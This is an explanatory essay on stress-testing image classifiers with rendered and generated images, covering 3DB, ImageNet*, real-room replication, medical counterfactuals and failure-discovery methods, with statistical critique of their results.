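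Vendrow and colleagues found a real pair much like this. "In the water" and "studio lighting" had similar absolute impacts, but the slope was higher for water. Slopes were generally lower for lighting shifts than for background shifts, and changes to the object's attributes, such as its colour, fell in between. So a company that sorts studio photographs of products shouldn't expect a model with a better ImageNet score to sort them much better. It should instead compare candidate models on studio pictures or add such pictures to the training data.

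The paper doesn't establish why lighting behaves this way. One possibility is that some of the pictures are bad. If a quarter of the pictures for a shift were unrecognisable to any model, and the shift otherwise did no harm, models that score 70% and 80% without the shift would score 52.5% and 60% with it. The slope would be 0.75 even though the models had no weakness. The filter should remove many such pictures, but a tester would want to look at a sample before attributing a low slope to the classifiers.

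The slopes matter because earlier results had made overall accuracy look like a fairly safe guide. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models' accuracies on ordinary and shifted images followed a precise straight line for several datasets, including ImageNet and the later copy of its test set, though other shifts were less predictable. But such a line can hide groups of images on which the pattern reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted datasets for these groups in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. In photographs from wildlife cameras at a new location, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.89 overall but −0.77 for a group of about 1,000 images, 16% of the set. Models that did better on ordinary pictures tended to do worse on this group, which included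 many images that showed partly hidden animals or came from infrared cameras.

Salaudeen and colleagues chose those images because they reversed the pattern, which makes the negative correlation less surprising. But they tested the selection on models they hadn't used to make it, and random selections kept the positive correlation. A similar reversal could be hidden within a single ImageNet* shift, whose slope averages over up to 1,000 classes, so a high slope for "in the water" doesn't guarantee that a more accurate model will be better at recognising boats there.

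## Do the failures hold for real images, and which ones do the tools miss?

A failure on a rendered mug or a generated dog is useful to a tester only if the classifier would also fail on a photograph of the same scene. Leclerc and colleagues tested this directly by rebuilding 3DB scenes in a real room. Vendrow and colleagues used a few photographs of plates, but otherwise made a weaker check of whether people could see the requested object and shift in the generated pictures.

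### Rebuilding the renderings in a real room

Leclerc and colleagues set up a studio room and built a 3D copy of it, using reference photographs for the shapes and materials and a high-resolution panorama for the lighting. According to their blog post, they also gathered eight objects, including the coffee mug, that closely matched their 3D models.

3DB rendered each object in the virtual room at realistic positions and angles, and ResNet-18 classified the images. For each object, the team picked five renderings that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, for 80 scenes in total. To recreate a scene, they put the real object roughly in place and used an iPhone app to overlay a see-through copy of the rendering, or only its edges, on the camera view. They then lined up the object with the overlay and took the photograph.

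The classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both in about 85% of the scenes (about 68 of 80). This figure combines two rates. The *positive predictive value* is the share of correctly classified renderings whose photographs the classifier also got right. The *negative predictive value* is the share of misclassified renderings whose photographs it also got wrong. Someone debugging a model will care more about the negative value, because it is the chance that a failure in simulation also occurs in the real photograph.

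Because the two groups are the same size, overall agreement is the plain average of the two values. Suppose the renderings carried no information about the photographs, and the classifier got a share $q$ of the photographs right in either group. The positive value would be $q$ and the negative value $1-q$, so agreement would be

$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Chance agreement is therefore 50%, however hard the photographs are. With unbalanced groups it could be much higher. If the classifier got 90% of the renderings and of the photographs wrong, the results would match 82% of the time by chance.

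Agreement of 85% is a good result, and 80 scenes are enough to rule out chance. The 95% confidence interval would be about 76% to 91% if the scenes were independent, but it should be somewhat wider because each object appears in ten of them. The rates for individual objects are much less certain because one photograph changes an object's rate by ten percentage points.

A match means only that both answers were right or both were wrong. If the classifier called the rendered mug a bucket and the real one a trash can, that would count as a match, even though the two errors might have different causes. The test also doesn't compare how much a factor, such as the liquid in the mug, matters in simulation and in reality. Leclerc and colleagues don't describe how they chose the five scenes in each group, and clear-cut cases would probably match more often than a random selection.

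The biggest limit is that Leclerc and colleagues copied the room with great care, while most users will put their objects into downloaded panoramas, as the team did in its own background study. They had also adjusted the objects' materials by hand, yet agreement still tended to be lower for metal objects, such as the hammer and the drill, than for the bowl, the mug and the sandal. They suggest that finer tuning of the materials might help, but they didn't test this. In his 2024 doctoral thesis, *Robust Computer Vision beyond Lₚ Adversaries*, Leclerc proposes a low-cost scanning process that captures an object's shape and material properties together, which would replace some of the hand work.

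### The mug and the bowl on plain white

The classifier often failed to recognise some of the 3D objects, even in easy poses on a white background. It recognised the mug in 13.4% of these renderings, compared with 42% of ImageNet's photographs of mugs. For the bowl, the figures were 17.5% and 84%. But rendering doesn't make every object harder to recognise. The classifier recognised the baseball and the lemon in all of their plain renderings, but in only 66% and 76% of their photographs.

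This comparison is loose because the ImageNet figure covers many bowls in many settings, while the other figure covers a single bowl. If that bowl has an unusual shape, the classifier might also do badly on real photographs of it. A white background removes the table, the food and anything else that might have helped the classifier.

The physical test gives some support to such explanations. The mug and the bowl were among the objects whose renderings best predicted the results on photographs, which would be surprising if their 3D models were poor copies. But the test used photographs taken in the studio room, with its own background and light. Photographing the same mug and bowl against white paper would be an easy way to check whether the renderings also predict results on a white background.

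Whatever the cause, the classifier recognises this mug in only 13.4% of easy views, so accuracy on it can't fall much further. A drop of ten percentage points would be nearly total failure for the mug but a modest weakness for the lemon.

### What people saw in the generated pictures

To check ImageNet*, Vendrow and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images with one label, either an ImageNet class such as "golden retriever" or a shift such as "on the beach", and selected every image that matched it. Five workers went through each grid. The images came from ImageNet*, Bing and the LAION-5B collection, with real ImageNet photographs for comparison. The shifts were night, snow, a beach, the colour blue and a sketch.

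Workers saw the requested object and the requested shift more often in the ImageNet* pictures than in Bing's. The LAION pictures showed the shift about as often as the ImageNet* ones but more often lacked the object. Filtering the ImageNet* pictures with CLIP improved the results on both tasks. Human judgments are useful here because the filter selects for high CLIP scores, so a high score would be weak evidence that it works.

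The workers' checks were less demanding than what ImageNet* requires. A worker would select an empty plate as readily as a full one, so the study could not have detected the confounding shift in the plate example. The workers also judged whether a picture showed a golden retriever, not whether the dog looked like ImageNet's golden retrievers. A picture can pass both checks and still be easier or harder for a classifier than a real photograph of the same thing.

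The share of pictures that survived the filter varied widely between shifts:

| Requested picture | Share that passed the filter |
|---|---|
| No shift | 92.6% |
| In bright sunlight | 89.9% |
| In the grass | 80.3% |
| In the snow | 73.2% |
| In the fog | 59.3% |
| In the rain | 48.3% |
| As embroidery | 33.0% |
| With a person | 29.9% |

With 50 pictures per class to begin with, the last row leaves an average of about 15.

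Dünkel and colleagues found that CLIP-only filtering discards valid but hard pictures, and this bias can be larger when yields are low. In a made-up example, 100 foggy pictures all contain the right object. The classifier gets 80% of the 60 clear ones right and 30% of the 40 murky ones, or 60% overall. If its accuracy without fog is 85%, the true drop is 25 points. A filter that throws out the murky pictures would reduce the measured drop to 5 points.

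Vendrow and colleagues compare each shift with unshifted pictures of the same classes, so missing classes don't distort the drop. This doesn't correct for selection within a class, where the filter removes about 41% of the foggy pictures but only about 7% of the unshifted ones. A tester could look for this bias by loosening the object threshold, inspecting the extra pictures by hand to remove any that lack the object, and checking whether the drop grows. Leaving those pictures in would exaggerate the drop.

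Dünkel and colleagues also had people check the pictures that passed their filter. About 1% of the pictures in the final benchmark did not show the right class.

### Do generated shifts predict real drops?

Dünkel and colleagues also compared generated weather with real weather, using OOD-CV, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object with labels for individual conditions such as snow, rain and fog. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training photographs, then tested it on the real bad-weather photographs and on generated images with increasingly severe weather.

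On the generated pictures, accuracy stayed near 95% until the severity setting passed 1.5. It began to fall at 2.0, most of all in fog, but stayed higher than on the real photographs. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other differences in the real collection, such as image quality, size and noise, which would make the real photographs a poor measure of weather alone. Generated fog may also be easier to see through than real fog, and the comparison can't fully separate the two explanations.

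The severity settings also show that model rankings can change with the strength of a shift, which a test with only "snow" or "no snow", such as ImageNet*, can't detect. When Dünkel and colleagues gradually turned pictures into paintings, one type of network did better than its rivals at low strength and worse at high strength. A ranking from ImageNet* therefore reflects whatever amount of snow the generator happens to draw. In the cartoon shift, models often failed abruptly at one setting, perhaps because ImageNet has a "comic book" class, which is a fair label for a cartoon of a dog.

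A closer test of prediction comes from medicine. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on chest X-rays and mammograms. The generators can make an existing image look as if it came from another type of scanner, while keeping most of the patient's anatomy. They can also alter an X-ray to match a different recorded sex.

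The researchers trained classifiers on one group of images, such as X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners. They then measured how performance changed on altered images and on real images from the other group, which they had matched for diagnosis and age. For the mammograms, they matched the groups by breast density, which those classifiers had to judge. They measured performance by average precision and AUC rather than accuracy. Both measure how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.

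The correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.93 for X-ray scanners, 0.85 for recorded sex, 0.95 when both changed and 0.69 for mammogram scanners. Simple edits such as extra contrast or blur did much worse. The best reached 0.30 for X-ray scanners, though the researchers tried each edit at only one strength.

The 0.93 is less impressive than it looks. It pools 18 results, nine for each direction of the scanner change, and real performance fell in one direction and rose in the other. Any method that gets those two directions right will show a high correlation, even if it can't tell a robust classifier from a fragile one. Stammel and colleagues also report Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If a method separated the two groups perfectly and ordered the nine classifiers in each at random,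 the expected value would be

$$\tau = \frac{9 \times 9}{\binom{18}{2}} = \frac{81}{153} \approx 0.53.$$

The reported value is 0.49. So the X-ray scanner results are good evidence that altered images can predict which scanner changes will cause problems, but they don't help a hospital much in choosing between classifiers for the same new scanner. The value for recorded sex, 0.70, is more encouraging.

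For mammograms, the altered images predicted the direction of the change in 96% of cases but underestimated its size. On one older scanner, the average error was 0.031, barely better than the 0.033 from a simple adjustment of the image's tones.

The generators in the medical study had trained on images from the target scanners, though without the diagnoses, whereas ImageNet* relies on what Stable Diffusion learned about snow or dusk from captioned pictures. The medical study therefore supports the general idea of testing on generated counterfactual examples, but it doesn't confirm the drops that Vendrow and colleagues measured. Since the generated weather and the altered mammograms were both milder than their real counterparts, a small drop on generated images is weak evidence that a classifier is safe.

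### Choosing scenes by experimental design

A tester also has to decide which scenes to make. In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) uses a method from statistics called a fractional factorial design. Five factors with two settings each have 32 combinations, and the design can pick eight of them so that each pair of settings from two different factors appears equally often. The tester then compares how much the classifier's error varies between a factor's settings with how much it varies within them. If the ratio of the two, called $F$, is high, the factor matters.

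Eight runs are too few to separate the individual effects of five factors from the joint effects of pairs. This matters for 3DB because the rendered orange that failed at one zoom level in one mountain scene is a joint effect. With a design this small, researchers could miss it or attribute it to the wrong factor. Sarkar acknowledges that cases with many interactions may need larger designs and a fuller analysis.

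Sarkar tested the approach on simple computer-drawn images with planted flaws. In one experiment, a classifier learned to name shapes from images in which each shape's horizontal position revealed the answer and only a few orientations appeared. The analysis found both flaws, but it used 5,000 balanced test images, so it doesn't show that a few well-chosen scenes would have been enough. Adding training images aimed at the two flaws raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%, which was no better than the 82.4% reached by adding images drawn at random from the full range.

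In another experiment, the generator had a fault, a confounding shift in which changing an object's style also changed its size. The $F$ value for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and the value for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6, so errors that came partly from size were attributed to style. Sarkar treats the change in $F$ values as a way to detect such faults, but it was found by comparison with a faultless generator, which users of Stable Diffusion don't have.

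### Failures that nobody names

Even a better design can't find the effect of a factor that the user doesn't vary. If a classifier fails on mugs with writing on them, a 3DB user who varies only pose, light and background won't find out, and neither will an ImageNet* user who doesn't put writing in the prompt. In both tools' best-known examples, people got the idea of what to test by looking at pictures and noticing the coffee in the mugs or the missing food on the plates.

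Newer projects still have this limitation. In a master's thesis, Leinberger (2026) uses the game engine Unreal Engine 5 to test vision foundation models (large, general-purpose image models). Leinberger chose in advance which factors to vary in the renderings: viewpoint, material, lighting, background and fog.

Combinations of named factors are as much of a problem for ImageNet* as for 3DB. Its 23 shifts form 253 pairs. At 50 pictures per class, testing every pair would take 12.65 million pictures before filtering, though some pairs, such as red and blue, make little sense.

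Several methods from 2022 start from the errors instead. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal generated images, grouped the ones the classifier got wrong, and used another model to caption each group. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues looked for patterns in the numerical representations of images that go with mistakes. They captioned these patterns automatically and used Stable Diffusion to draw typical examples. Saachi Jain and Mądry worked on both this project and Dataset Interfaces.

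In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues present a system that searches LAION-5B for real pictures and adjusts the query towards the model's mistakes. A user confirms the failures at each step.

These methods can find weaknesses that no one suspected, but they give up much of the control that 3DB and ImageNet* offer. The pictures in a group may have several things in common, and the caption includes only what the captioning model detects. For example, a group of empty plates photographed outdoors might get the caption "plates on grass", which leaves out that the plates are empty. If a group contains only misclassified pictures, its error rate is 100% by construction, so the tester needs new pictures that fit the caption to estimate the real rate. The methods also can't find failures on things that the generator never produces or the collection doesn't contain.

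Other researchers optimise the scene itself. Leclerc and colleagues write that these studies typically use a renderer that can calculate how a small change to an object's texture, shape or lighting would affect the picture, and they adjust the scene until the classifier fails. This finds failures efficiently, but the failures are closer to worst cases, and the method doesn't show how often such scenes would appear in real photographs.

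In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues searched for images on which better models do worse, using a method that needs no list of factors. To learn whether hidden animals or infrared cameras caused the errors in the wildlife photographs they found, the researchers would need pictures that differ in one feature at a time. 3DB could supply these by hiding part of a rendered animal while keeping the camera and light the same.
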